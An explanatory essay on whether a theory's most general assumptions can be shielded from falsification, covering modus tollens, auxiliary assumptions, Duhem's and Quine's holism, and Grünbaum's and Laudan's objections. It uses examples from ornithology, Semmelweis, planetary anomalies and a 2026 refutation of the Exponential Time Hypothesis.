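# Can the highest-level assumptions of a theory become immune to falsification?

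## Testing an assumption through what follows from it

Some statements in a scientific theory describe one object at one time, others cover everything of a kind, and a few are so general that, combined with particular facts, they imply much of the rest. Scientists test these most general statements indirectly, by working out what they would observe if the statements were true and checking whether they observe it. These predictions also depend on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction seldom shows that the general statement is false. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how much this protects general statements from falsification, and whether it can ever make them immune.

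In practice, people can protect a false assumption as easily as a true one by blaming each failed prediction on something else. They can also drop a good assumption too early because of a failure that had another cause.

### A prediction and its premises

Suppose an ornithologist holds that every adult bird nests each spring at the place where it hatched. (The claim is invented, and real birds are less tidy.) To test it she picks a tern that carries ring number 47, and reasons like this:

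- H: Every adult bird nests each spring at the place where it hatched.
- A1: Tern 47 hatched on the north island.
- A2: Tern 47 is alive this spring, and adult.
- O: So tern 47 nests on the north island this spring.

O follows deductively from H, A1 and A2. In *Scientific Inquiry*, the philosopher Carl Hempel defines a valid deduction as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. In spring, observers check every nest on the north island. Tern 47 is not there, so O is false.

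If the truth of the premises would guarantee O, and O is false, then at least one of them is false. Logicians call this inference modus tollens. In its simplest form, only one premise, H, is under test: if H is true, then O is true; O is false; therefore H is false.

Hempel's example comes from the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. In 1846, childbed fever killed 11.4 per cent of the mothers in one maternity division and 2.7 per cent in the division next to it, and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why. One conjecture was that fright caused the difference. To reach a dying woman in the deadlier division, a priest had to walk through five wards behind an attendant ringing a bell. If fright was the cause, the death rate should have fallen once the priest came silently by a roundabout route. Semmelweis persuaded him to do this, but the death rate did not fall, so Semmelweis dropped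 the conjecture.

A successful prediction, by contrast, does not prove the hypothesis. If the observers had found tern 47 on the north island, H would not have followed, because the bird might have gone there for the fish. Inferring H from the truth of O is the fallacy of "affirming the consequent", and Semmelweis's work shows how it can mislead. He came to think that doctors were carrying matter from corpses into the wards on their hands, and predicted that washing them in chlorinated lime would reduce deaths. The death rate in the deadlier division did fall, to 1.27 per cent in 1848. But his original hypothesis, that corpses were essentially the only source of the matter causing the fever, was false, because matter from living patients turned out to cause it too.

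The simple form of modus tollens does not fit the terns, however. H contains nothing about ring 47 or any island, so O does not follow from H alone. It followed from H, A1 and A2 together, and all that its failure establishes is

not (H and A1 and A2),

which means that at least one of the three is false. There are eight ways to assign "true" or "false" to three statements. The missing tern rules out exactly one of the eight, the one in which all three are true, and H is still true in three of the remaining seven. Tern 47 may have died over the winter. Or someone may have copied a ring number wrongly five years ago.

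A1 and A2 are *auxiliary assumptions*, meaning further claims needed to deduce a prediction. Predictions are hard to make without them. The philosophers Earman and Salmon illustrate this with Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a constant temperature. To predict that a cubic foot of gas will shrink to half a cubic foot, we must add the starting pressure, the increase in pressure and the assumption that the temperature stays constant. We must also assume that the thermometer and the pressure gauge work. Earman and Salmon distinguish the starting conditions from the "auxiliary hypotheses" about instruments. The difference matters little for the question of immunity, since a mistake in either can make a prediction wrong, so "auxiliary assumption" will cover both.

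The Vienna tests also relied on auxiliary assumptions. The teaching notes *Testing hypotheses (cont.)* explain that the hand-washing test assumed that chlorinated lime destroys infectious matter. If the deaths had continued, Semmelweis could have blamed the lime. Even the test of the priest, which seems a straightforward case of modus tollens, assumed that the patients no longer knew when a priest was passing.

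Karl Popper concluded in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a false prediction falsifies "the whole system" used to deduce it, including the starting conditions. The false prediction alone does not show which statement is wrong, and it leaves a statement unaffected only if the deduction did not use that statement. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued this for physics specifically.

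### Top-level assumptions and deductive embedding

Popper orders a theory's statements by generality, with the axioms at the top and the less general statements that follow from them below. In the example, H is above the claim that every adult tern nests where it hatched, which is above the prediction about tern 47. A *top-level assumption* is a general claim from which scientists deduce a theory's predictions with the help of other claims. The label describes the claim's place in a deduction and doesn't imply that the claim is certain or especially well supported. The label is also relative, because H would move down a level if an ornithologist derived it from a law about all animals.

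*Deductive embedding* means placing an assumption in a system of deductions so that observations can test it only through other statements. In *The First Decade (1948-57)*, Wesley Salmon says that Richard Braithwaite's 1953 book seems to treat scientific explanation as embedding the thing to be explained in a deductive system. Here the term is applied to testing, and embedding comes in degrees. "All swans are white" is hardly embedded at all, and black swans in Australia refuted it. Earman and Salmon's example at the other extreme is "Every proton contains three quarks", which physicists can check only through the results of very complex experiments. H is somewhere between the two, because anyone can watch a tern, but finding out where it hatched takes records and some luck.

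Generality alone does not protect an assumption from refutation. H, a claim about all birds, entails the claim about terns given only that terns are birds, so if the claim about terns is false, H is false too. The missing bird does not refute H because A1 and A2 are also needed to deduce the prediction that was tested. A very general assumption often needs many such additional statements before it yields anything observable, which is probably why generality and protection so often go together.

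An assumption's high level can even make scientists more likely to blame it. Popper considers a case in which a theory has passed many tests and someone then proposes a new, more general hypothesis to explain it. If fresh consequences of the new hypothesis fail, scientists "may well" blame it alone and keep the older theory. Imagine that decades of ringing support the claim about terns, that the ornithologist proposes H to explain it, and that geese then turn out to nest in widely scattered places, contrary to H's prediction. Most of her colleagues would give up H and keep the claim about terns. They would be using judgement, since the prediction about geese also depends on auxiliary assumptions, but sparing H because it was the most general claim would be an odd reading of the evidence.

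### Falsifiable and falsified

A statement is *falsifiable* if some possible observation report would contradict it. Popper (1959) gives a more exact definition in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He uses "basic statements" for all the statements, true or false, that could describe a particular observable event. A theory is falsifiable if it is inconsistent with at least one basic statement, and the basic statements it is inconsistent with are its potential falsifiers.

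A potential falsifier need not be true. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) gives the example of a report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten between 10 and 11 in the morning of 16 May 1934. The report is false, but "All swans are white" is still falsifiable because it contradicts the report. Popper also mentions Einstein's principle that a body's inertia is proportional to its gravitational mass. The principle has many potential falsifiers, but the experimenters who tried to find a true one, from Eötvös to Dicke, found only further agreement with the principle.

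H is falsifiable because this report would contradict it: "Tern 47 hatched on the north island, is alive and adult this spring, and is nesting on the south island." The bare report that tern 47 is not nesting on the north island does not contradict H. H was already falsifiable when the observers came back without finding the bird and nobody knew what to blame. If they later photograph tern 47 on a southern nest, and the ornithologist herself ringed it as a chick on the north island, they have a *direct refutation*, a result that contradicts an assumption without help from a doubtful auxiliary assumption.

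By contrast, no report of what people can see contradicts the claim about quarks unless other statements connect quarks with instrument readings. The system that includes those statements has many potential falsifiers among such reports. Whether to call the claim itself falsifiable therefore depends partly on how much of the system one counts along with it.

Calling a statement *falsified* is different, because it means that people have accepted a report that contradicts it. Popper also requires the contradicting result to be an effect that others can reproduce. A single report of a tern on the wrong island might come from a misread ring. Even the finding that O is false depends on a search, and the observers may have missed a nest. Doubt never becomes logically impossible, since a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or that the conflict is only apparent.

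Popper later complained that an entire literature had confused two meanings of "falsifiable". The word can mean that a theory contradicts some possible report, or that someone could prove conclusively that the theory is false. No empirical theory is falsifiable in the second sense. The complaint seems fair, because scientists' inability to finally prove a theory false does not imply that the theory is compatible with every observation or that falsifications are arbitrary.

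### Four meanings of "immune"

"Immune to falsification" is even less precise. It can mean at least four things, and an argument for one usually doesn't support the others.

A statement may be immune to falsification *by logical form*, because no observation report could contradict it. An example is "Somewhere, at some time, a bird has nested where it hatched." One such bird would verify the statement, but no list of birds that nested elsewhere could contradict it, because the list would never cover every place and time. Popper's example is the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If the devil doesn't appear, that doesn't contradict the claim, because the performers may have left out a step.

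H was immune *by position* on the day the search found nothing. Its wording did not make it unfalsifiable, but the test also relied on A1 and A2, and while both were open to doubt, the result could not single out H as false. An assumption has this kind of immunity only relative to a particular test, and can lose it. A radio transmitter on tern 47, for example, would settle whether the bird was alive, leaving only one of A1 and A2 in doubt.

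People can also make an assumption immune by decision. If the ornithologist rules that the ringing record must be wrong whenever a bird seems to nest away from its birthplace, no observation of a tern can count against H, even though H's wording and its place in the deduction have not changed. Changing the meaning of a word has the same effect. Popper imagines someone who is shown a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan because whiteness is essential to swans. Popper's rules of method are largely meant to forbid such moves.

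The strongest claim is that an assumption is *absolutely* immune, meaning that it could never be rational to revise it, no matter what anyone observed or which rival theory appeared. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine denied that there are any such assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that Quine thought a person could decide to keep any belief "come what may" by making drastic enough changes to other beliefs, but that every belief, including the laws of logic, is in principle open to revision.

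A1 and A2 gave H temporary immunity by position. The question for the following sections is whether deductive embedding can produce any of the other three kinds of immunity in a mature science, where testing an assumption may depend on hundreds of auxiliary ones.

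## What a failed prediction refutes

If a valid argument has a false conclusion, modus tollens shows that at least one premise is false, but a false premise doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Suppose ornithologists find that geese nest in scattered places rather than where they hatched, so that H, the claim that every adult bird nests where it hatched, is false. Tern 47 may still be nesting on the north island where it hatched, as predicted, so the finding only removes one reason to believe that prediction.

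A false conclusion therefore shows that at least one of the premises used to deduce it is false, but a false premise does not show that the conclusions deduced from it are false. This rule is easy to misapply when the deductions are long and the top-level assumption is famous. A recent case from mathematics shows how it works without auxiliary assumptions, since mathematical deductions do not depend on empirical facts.

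### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a problem about logical formulas such as

(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s) and (not q or not r or not s).

Each bracket contains at most three variables, some with a "not". The task is to say whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes every bracket true. Here, making p and s true and r false works. The obvious method is to try every choice. With n variables there are $2^n$ choices, which is 16 for the formula above and more than a billion billion for 60 variables.

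Cleverer methods are much faster. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, listed the best running time in August 2026 as about $1.307^n$ steps, or roughly $2^{0.386n}$. In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that for some number c greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{cn}$ steps. This *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) does not specify c. An algorithm taking $2^{0.1n}$ steps would have been a major advance, but it would not have contradicted ETH, because c might be 0.05. To refute ETH, researchers had to show that 3-SAT can be solved in $2^{cn}$ steps for every positive c.

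The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is about k-SAT, in which each bracket may contain up to k variables. According to SETH, the possible saving over trying every choice shrinks to nothing as k grows. For example, there is some k for which no algorithm can reduce the $2^n$ steps to $2^{0.99n}$. SETH entails ETH, so SETH is the higher-level assumption.

Nobody had proved either hypothesis. In *CSE 599I Course Notes*, Beame (2024) considered a conjecture of this kind reasonable because more than fifty years of work on problems like 3-SAT had barely improved on brute force. At about the same time, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote a note on why he believed ETH, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) after later developments had made it out of date. He noted that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which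 "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". His fellow blogger Lance Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers could not be completely confident in assumptions like SETH but were unlikely to disprove them soon.

### How theorems gave SETH more ways to fail

Computer scientists cared about SETH mostly because of what they could deduce from it. The best-known example is about edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string of letters into another. The edit distance from "tern" to "term" is 1. The textbook method fills in a table with a cell for each pair of positions, so it takes about $N^2$ steps for two strings of length $N$. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm is substantially faster, so even $N^{1.9}$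 steps would be too few.

Their proof translates formulas into strings. Take a formula with n variables and split the variables into two halves, each of which has $2^{n/2}$ possible choices of "true" and "false". Backurs and Indyk encode all the choices for one half in one long string and all the choices for the other half in a second string. They do this in such a way that the edit distance between the strings reveals whether some choice for the first half and some choice for the second together satisfy the formula. Each string has a length N of roughly $2^{n/2}$. An algorithm that computed edit distance in $N^{1.9}$ steps would therefore solve the formula in about

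$$(2^{n/2})^{1.9} = 2^{0.95n}$$

steps, whatever the length of the brackets. SETH says that for some bracket length this cannot be done.

Anyone who believed SETH could use the theorem to conclude that edit distance is hard. But "if SETH is true, there is no fast algorithm for edit distance" is logically equivalent to "if there is a fast algorithm for edit distance, SETH is false". A geneticist who found a fast algorithm for computing the edit distance between strings of DNA would therefore have refuted SETH, even without having thought about logical formulas.

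Every theorem of this form added another way to refute SETH or ETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes two more. A sufficiently fast algorithm for finding k mutually connected points in a network would have refuted ETH, and one for the "orthogonal vectors" problem would have refuted SETH. That problem gives two lists of strings of 0s and 1s and asks whether some string from the first list and some string from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Deductive embedding made these assumptions easier to refute because the theorems supplied every other premise, leaving only the assumption itself to reject.

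Two related hypotheses were refuted when a consequence they shared turned out to be false. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm can determine in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero. The APSP hypothesis was the same claim, with $n^3$ in place of $n^2$, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Earlier researchers had proved that if either hypothesis is true, a certain problem about triangles in sparse networks has no fast algorithm. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gave a fast algorithm for the triangle problem. Combined with the earlier proofs, it yields algorithms that take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. These reductions in the exponent are tiny, but the hypotheses had ruled out any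 fixed reduction.

### The refutation of October 2026

ETH fell three weeks later by a more direct route. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT itself that takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever positive c someone proposes, the algorithm needs fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps on all large enough formulas, so no c has the property that ETH requires. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted ETH independently. One of the company's internal research models had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

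SETH entails ETH and ETH is false, so SETH is false by modus tollens. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm also works for k-SAT with any fixed k, so it contradicts SETH directly.

Defenders of ETH had no instrument or starting condition to blame, so they could question only the proof. Both companies had written their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but a person still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Within days other researchers had posted simpler proofs. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted one that Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes as elementary,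 self-contained and 18 pages long.

These proofs refute the exact wording of ETH, which is a claim about formulas of unlimited size. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (the bracketed parts), far more than any computer could store. Someone who believed only that large, awkward formulas take a very long time in practice has no reason to change their mind.

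### What happened to the conclusions

By then the literature contained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of theorems of the form "if ETH is true, problem X has no fast algorithm". *WIRED* declared in a headline that decades of computer science research were irrelevant. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) quotes the headline in order to disagree with it, and is mostly right. The theorems are still true, since an if-then statement can be true when its "if" part is false, but researchers can no longer use them to conclude that X is hard.

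The claim that no algorithm computes edit distance in $N^{1.9}$ steps is still open. The new algorithms solve formulas quickly, but they don't help compare strings, because Backurs and Indyk's translation turns formulas into strings and not the other way round. The claim also follows from the conjecture that the orthogonal vectors problem has no fast algorithm, and Chukhin notes that this conjecture is still open too. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT produces formulas with so many variables that the faster algorithm doesn't help.

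Some of the conclusions turned out to be false. One was about Independent Set, the problem of whether a network contains a given number of points with no direct connections between them. ETH implied that solving it takes exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that, since October 2026, this is known to be false for Independent Set and several similar problems.

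The failure of ETH refutes the claim that Independent Set takes exponential time because researchers had also found a compact translation in the opposite direction, from Independent Set to 3-SAT. That translation proves a second implication, "if Independent Set takes exponential time, then so does 3-SAT". ETH is the conclusion of this implication, so by modus tollens its failure refutes the premise. Where no such translation exists, the failure of ETH does not refute what was deduced from it. If the chosen points must also form a connected network, for example, a natural encoding needs about n log n variables, too many for the new bounds to give a subexponential algorithm.

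A conclusion that has lost one premise can sometimes be deduced from another. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. In a form that Brunner and colleagues prove equivalent to the original, SH is the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which rules out even $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps. The exponent of the October algorithms is smaller than $cn$ for every positive $c$ once $n$ is large enough, but still larger than $n^{0.99}$, so these algorithms don't refute SH. Many of the results that were deduced from ETH then follow from SH in a slightly weaker form. For example, ETH ruled out finding a tour through every point of a network drawn without crossings in $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$ steps, and SH rules out doing so in $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps.

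ETH is still refuted. SH is a weaker claim, and a better algorithm could refute it in the same way. Brunner and colleagues have already listed what to fall back on if that happens. Gasarch suggests a similar retreat for 3SUM, to the conjecture that no algorithm does substantially better than $n^{1.5}$, "at least until AI gives an $O(n^{1.499999})$ algorithm".

### Duhem's argument

Physicists rarely have premises as secure as a proved theorem. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argues that this changes what an experiment can refute, and his main example is about polarized light. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a ray of polarized light are parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener set out to prove him wrong. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann was right, a beam of suitably polarized light reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam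 and produce alternating dark and light bands. When Wiener did the experiment, the bands did not appear, and he concluded that Neumann's assumption was false.

Duhem's objection has four premises:

1. To deduce a prediction from a disputed hypothesis, a physicist also uses other propositions that nobody is disputing at the time.
2. To establish whether the predicted event happened, the physicist uses still more propositions, because reading an instrument depends on a theory of how the instrument works.
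3. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of all these propositions is false.
4. The experiment does not indicate which one.

The experiment alone therefore cannot refute the disputed hypothesis. A physicist who concludes that it is false is trusting all the other propositions, and Duhem says this conclusion is as secure as the physicist's confidence in them.

Wiener had relied on several such propositions. He assumed that light consists of simple periodic vibrations, that these are perpendicular to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the darkening of a photographic plate shows this intensity. Duhem mentions many more. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is compatible with what Wiener saw if intensity depends on the average *potential* energy rather than the average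 kinetic energy.

Duhem also argued that "crucial experiments", which are supposed to decide between two rival theories, cannot do so. Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. The physicist François Arago thought this refuted the projectile theory for good. According to Duhem, it refuted only Newton's system as a whole, which also included assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles. Even refuting the projectile theory would not have proved that light is a wave, because nobody can be sure that these are the only two possibilities.

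Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one.

The first two premises are less general than Duhem's wording suggests. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, points to Kepler's law that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If many observed positions of a planet do not lie on such an ellipse, astronomers have surely falsified the law. Even this test relies on assumptions, such as the correctness of the calculation that turns sightings from a moving Earth into positions in space. But an auxiliary assumption protects a hypothesis only if someone has a reason to doubt the assumption, and here nobody does. Newton's first law of motion, that a body keeps its velocity when no force acts on it,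 is a better example for Duhem. Gillies finds that no observation statement follows from this law alone.

Duhem limited the argument to physics. He contrasted the physicist with a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether an animal loses movement but not feeling. He weakened the contrast by admitting that a physiologist who reads a thermometer also trusts physics. Later philosophers have mostly extended the argument to every science, and Quine extended it to all beliefs.

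### Counting the combinations

The missing tern ruled out one of eight combinations of truth values. Neumann's assumption and the four auxiliary assumptions listed above, ignoring the others, have $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The missing bands rule out only the one in which all five statements are true. That leaves 15 of the 16 combinations in which Neumann's assumption is true, and all 16 in which it is false.

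With m auxiliary assumptions, a failed prediction leaves $2^m - 1$ combinations in which the assumption under test is true and $2^m$ in which it is false:

| Auxiliary assumptions | Combinations at the start | Left with the assumption true | Left with it false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 1,023 | 1,024 |

ETH belongs in the top row, where one contrary result rules out every combination in which the assumption being tested is true. Wiener's experiment belongs in the row with 15 and 16. Logically, adding the first auxiliary assumption makes the biggest difference, because a single doubtful auxiliary is enough to keep the assumption being tested from being refuted.

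The combinations are not equally likely, so Neumann's chances did not fall from 16 in 32 to 15 in 31. Some of the 15 contradict what countless photographs suggest about how photographic plates respond to light. The count also changes as physicists settle the auxiliary assumptions by other means. If they establish all of them except the one about kinetic energy, only four combinations are possible at the start. The missing bands rule out one, and Neumann is right in one of the remaining three, the combination Poincaré described. If they also establish the kinetic energy assumption, Neumann is wrong.

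A combination that the failed prediction does not rule out is also not yet a theory. Poincaré worked out what optics would look like if intensity depended on potential energy, but the other 14 combinations might not yield a working account of light even if someone tried to develop them. Duhem said that physicists could "undoubtedly" have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had cared to, but that was a guess about physics that his logical argument does not support.

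### Uranus and Mercury

Two anomalies in the orbits of planets illustrate this. In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was not where they had calculated it would be. Their calculations used Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity, together with auxiliary assumptions, including that only gravity acts on the planets and that there are seven planets.

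John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Each calculated the mass and position an eighth planet would need to pull Uranus off its expected course. In 1846, observers found Neptune less than a degree from where Leverrier had predicted.

Astronomers had a similar problem with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, slowly moves around the sun, and it was moving slightly faster than Newton's laws and the known planets could explain. In 1898, Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds per century, less than an eightieth of a degree. Leverrier had already tried what worked for Uranus and proposed another undiscovered planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun.

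Nobody ever found Vulcan. In 1915 Einstein proposed general relativity to replace Newton's theory, and physicists used it to calculate an excess of 42.89 arcseconds per century, well within Newcomb's margin. This time the mistake was in Newton's top-level assumptions.

In both cases, Newton's laws and a set of auxiliary assumptions, including one about the number of planets, entailed a false prediction. Leverrier blamed the assumption about the number of planets both times. This led him to discover Neptune in the first case, but in the second it led him to propose Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

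The difference in size between the two errors would have been a misleading guide to their causes. Mercury's discrepancy required a new theory of gravity, even though it was so small that, as Gillies remarks, it would have seemed sensible to attribute it to some minor auxiliary assumption.

A second test helped with Uranus. The proposal of an eighth planet implied that an observer who pointed a telescope at a particular part of the sky would see something new there, and this prediction could succeed or fail regardless of how Uranus moved. Its success showed that the assumption of seven planets was false, but not that Newton's laws were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the search for Neptune succeeded although Newton's theory was false. The theory's error was far too small to matter for Uranus. The failure to find Vulcan was less informative than finding Neptune, because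 a defender of Newton could still suppose that the planet was too faint to see in the sun's glare or that some other unseen matter was pulling on Mercury.

Any rule that assigns blame using only the logical form of a failed test must therefore treat Uranus and Mercury alike, and so get one of them wrong. If astronomers had always suspected the auxiliary assumptions first, they would have kept looking for Vulcan. If they had given up a theory whenever its predictions failed, they would have abandoned Newton's laws in the 1840s, some seventy years before they had anything better, and Adams and Leverrier could not have calculated where to look for Neptune.

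## Whether any assumption can be saved from any result

After the search for Vulcan failed, an astronomer could still have defended Newton's laws by looking for something else to blame. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that any statement can be defended in this way, "come what may".

### Quine's two claims

Quine's reason was *holism*, the view that observation tests statements in groups rather than individually. He applied it to everything we believe, from geography to logic, and compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. If an experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change something, but we have a lot of choice about what.

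Quine's example is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. If you walked down the street and saw none, you would normally give up the belief, but you could keep it by deciding that you were hallucinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that you could decide you were on a different street or did not know what brick looks like. Quine even allowed for changing the laws of logic that connect the belief to what you expected to see.

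Quine also concluded from the same picture that no statement is immune to revision. Some physicists and philosophers had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or not true. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and Einstein's replacement of Newton.

The two claims are consistent. If we can keep any statement, anyone can make an assumption immune by decision for as long as they like, but no assumption is absolutely immune if we can also revise any statement. A reader who remembers only "come what may" will think that Quine considered Newton's laws immune to evidence, when he denied that any statement is.

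Neither claim gives top-level assumptions any special protection, because you can keep a belief about brick houses in the same way. For Quine, general laws stand apart because we are more reluctant to change them. We prefer to disturb our beliefs as little as possible and want them to be simple. Giving up Newton's laws means reworking the theory of tides, comets and cannonballs, while giving up the belief about brick houses changes little else. This extra work is a reason for caution. But if calling a law "central" only means that we are unwilling to give it up, we can't also keep it because it is central.

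Quine later called his 1951 version of holism "needlessly strong". Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, quotes him as saying that a test involves only a cluster of sentences large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh argues that Quine changed his emphasis, not his view. Either way, when a prediction fails, usually only a few assumptions could realistically be at fault. Astronomers studying Mercury, for example, did not have to question unrelated everyday beliefs.

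### Grünbaum's objection

Grünbaum (1959) argued in *The Duhemian Argument* that Quine's first claim does not follow from Duhem's argument. Suppose that a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together entail O, but scientists observe O′, which is incompatible with O. If H is still to help explain O′, its defenders need a new auxiliary A′ such that H and A′ together entail O′. The logic of the failed prediction does not guarantee that such an A′ exists, so they have to find one in each case.

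A′ must also be non-trivial. Laudan (1965), in *Grünbaum on "The Duhemian Argument"*, points out that the simplest trick is to use O′ itself as A′. If tern 47 turns up on the south island, the ornithologist can add the assumption "Tern 47 is nesting on the south island". Her system then entails the observation, but H contributes nothing. A better replacement would be "Tern 47 hatched on the south island", which entails the observation only together with H and which she can check against the ringing records.

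Even a non-trivial replacement may be false. Vulcan, for example, was the kind of auxiliary that Grünbaum was asking for, but it didn't exist.

Laudan thinks Grünbaum was wrong to attribute to Duhem the claim that some change to a theory's auxiliary assumptions can always save it. Duhem allowed a physicist to try this, but admitted that it might fail.

Grünbaum also thought he had a counterexample, a case in which no replacement is available. It concerns whether some region of space has Euclidean geometry, in which, for example, the circumference of every circle is π times its diameter. Physicists can measure this with rods, but rods expand when they get warm. The laws that correct for this expansion refer to lengths, so they depend on geometry. Einstein had argued that measurements therefore test geometry and the physics of rods only together, which would let someone keep Euclidean geometry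 by changing the physics.

Grünbaum's answer, in outline, is that physicists can find out separately whether the rods need correcting:

1. Heat expands different materials by different amounts. If an iron rod and a wooden rod match in one place and still match wherever the physicists carry them, heat is not distorting them. To check this, the physicists only need to see whether the ends of the rods line up.
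2. In a region where the rods pass this check, the physicists can use them uncorrected.
3. If the measured circumference of a circle then differs from π times its diameter, the geometry there is not Euclidean.

Where heat does distort the rods, he proposed starting with any geometry, using it to correct the rods, measuring the geometry with them, and repeating the correction with the result. If the measured geometry eventually matches the one used to correct the rods, that geometry is the answer, but nothing guarantees a match.

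Step 1 is the weak point, because an influence that stretched iron and wood equally would leave the rods matching. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had proposed setting such "universal forces" to zero by convention. Grünbaum needs this convention too, but a determined defender of Euclidean geometry could refuse it. In *On the Conclusive Falsification of Scientific Hypotheses* (1969), Barrett argued that the example refutes none of the three theses Grünbaum might have been aiming at. Millman also judged the example unsuccessful, in *Falsification and Grünbaum's Duhemian theses* (1990).

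But the objection doesn't depend on the example. Anyone who says that a non-trivial replacement always exists has to give a reason, and the failure of a counterexample is not a reason.

The phases of Venus are a better case from real science. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Venus circles the earth and always stays roughly between the earth and the sun, so it should never look nearly full. Galileo saw through his telescope that it sometimes does look nearly full. Astronomers found no credible auxiliary assumption to blame and gave up Ptolemy's account of Venus. Those who wanted to keep the earth at the centre adopted Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth.

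### Quine's reply

Grünbaum objected that Quine's claim is unproved and probably false unless a defender may change the meanings of words, in which case it is true but uninteresting. In his example, we can keep the sentence "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by using "ordinary buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but we learn nothing about buttermilk.

In a 1962 letter, which Verhaegh quotes, Quine accepted the second option. He found Grünbaum's criticism persuasive and wrote that "the thesis as I have used it is probably trivial". He did not mind if people saved a law by changing what its words meant, because he doubted there was a sharp distinction between changing a meaning and changing a belief.

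He may be right that there is no sharp distinction, but the buttermilk case is clear enough without one. An astronomer in 1846 could have kept the sentence "There are seven planets" by refusing to call Neptune a planet, and Uranus would have moved in the same way. This keeps the sentence but changes its meaning. If that is all that "come what may" allows, it doesn't protect an assumption from evidence.

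### What logic permits and what is reasonable

Other writers drew much stronger conclusions from holism. The sociologist Harry Collins, for example, wrote that "the natural world in no way constrains what is believed to be". Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues that conclusions like this confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. The radical argument can be set out in five steps:

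1. A failed prediction refutes only the whole group of assumptions used to deduce it.
2. So we can make any one of them consistent with the result by giving up others.
3. We can also find new auxiliaries that, together with the threatened assumption, entail the result.
4. The repaired system is then as well supported as any rival that drops the assumption.
5. So it is always reasonable to keep the assumption.

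Laudan accepts the first two steps and, like Grünbaum, considers the third unproved. His main objection is to the fourth, and it applies even if the third is true. A system of assumptions can be consistent with some evidence, or entail it, without explaining it or gaining support from it. For instance, Popper would not count an already known result as a test of a system built to fit it.

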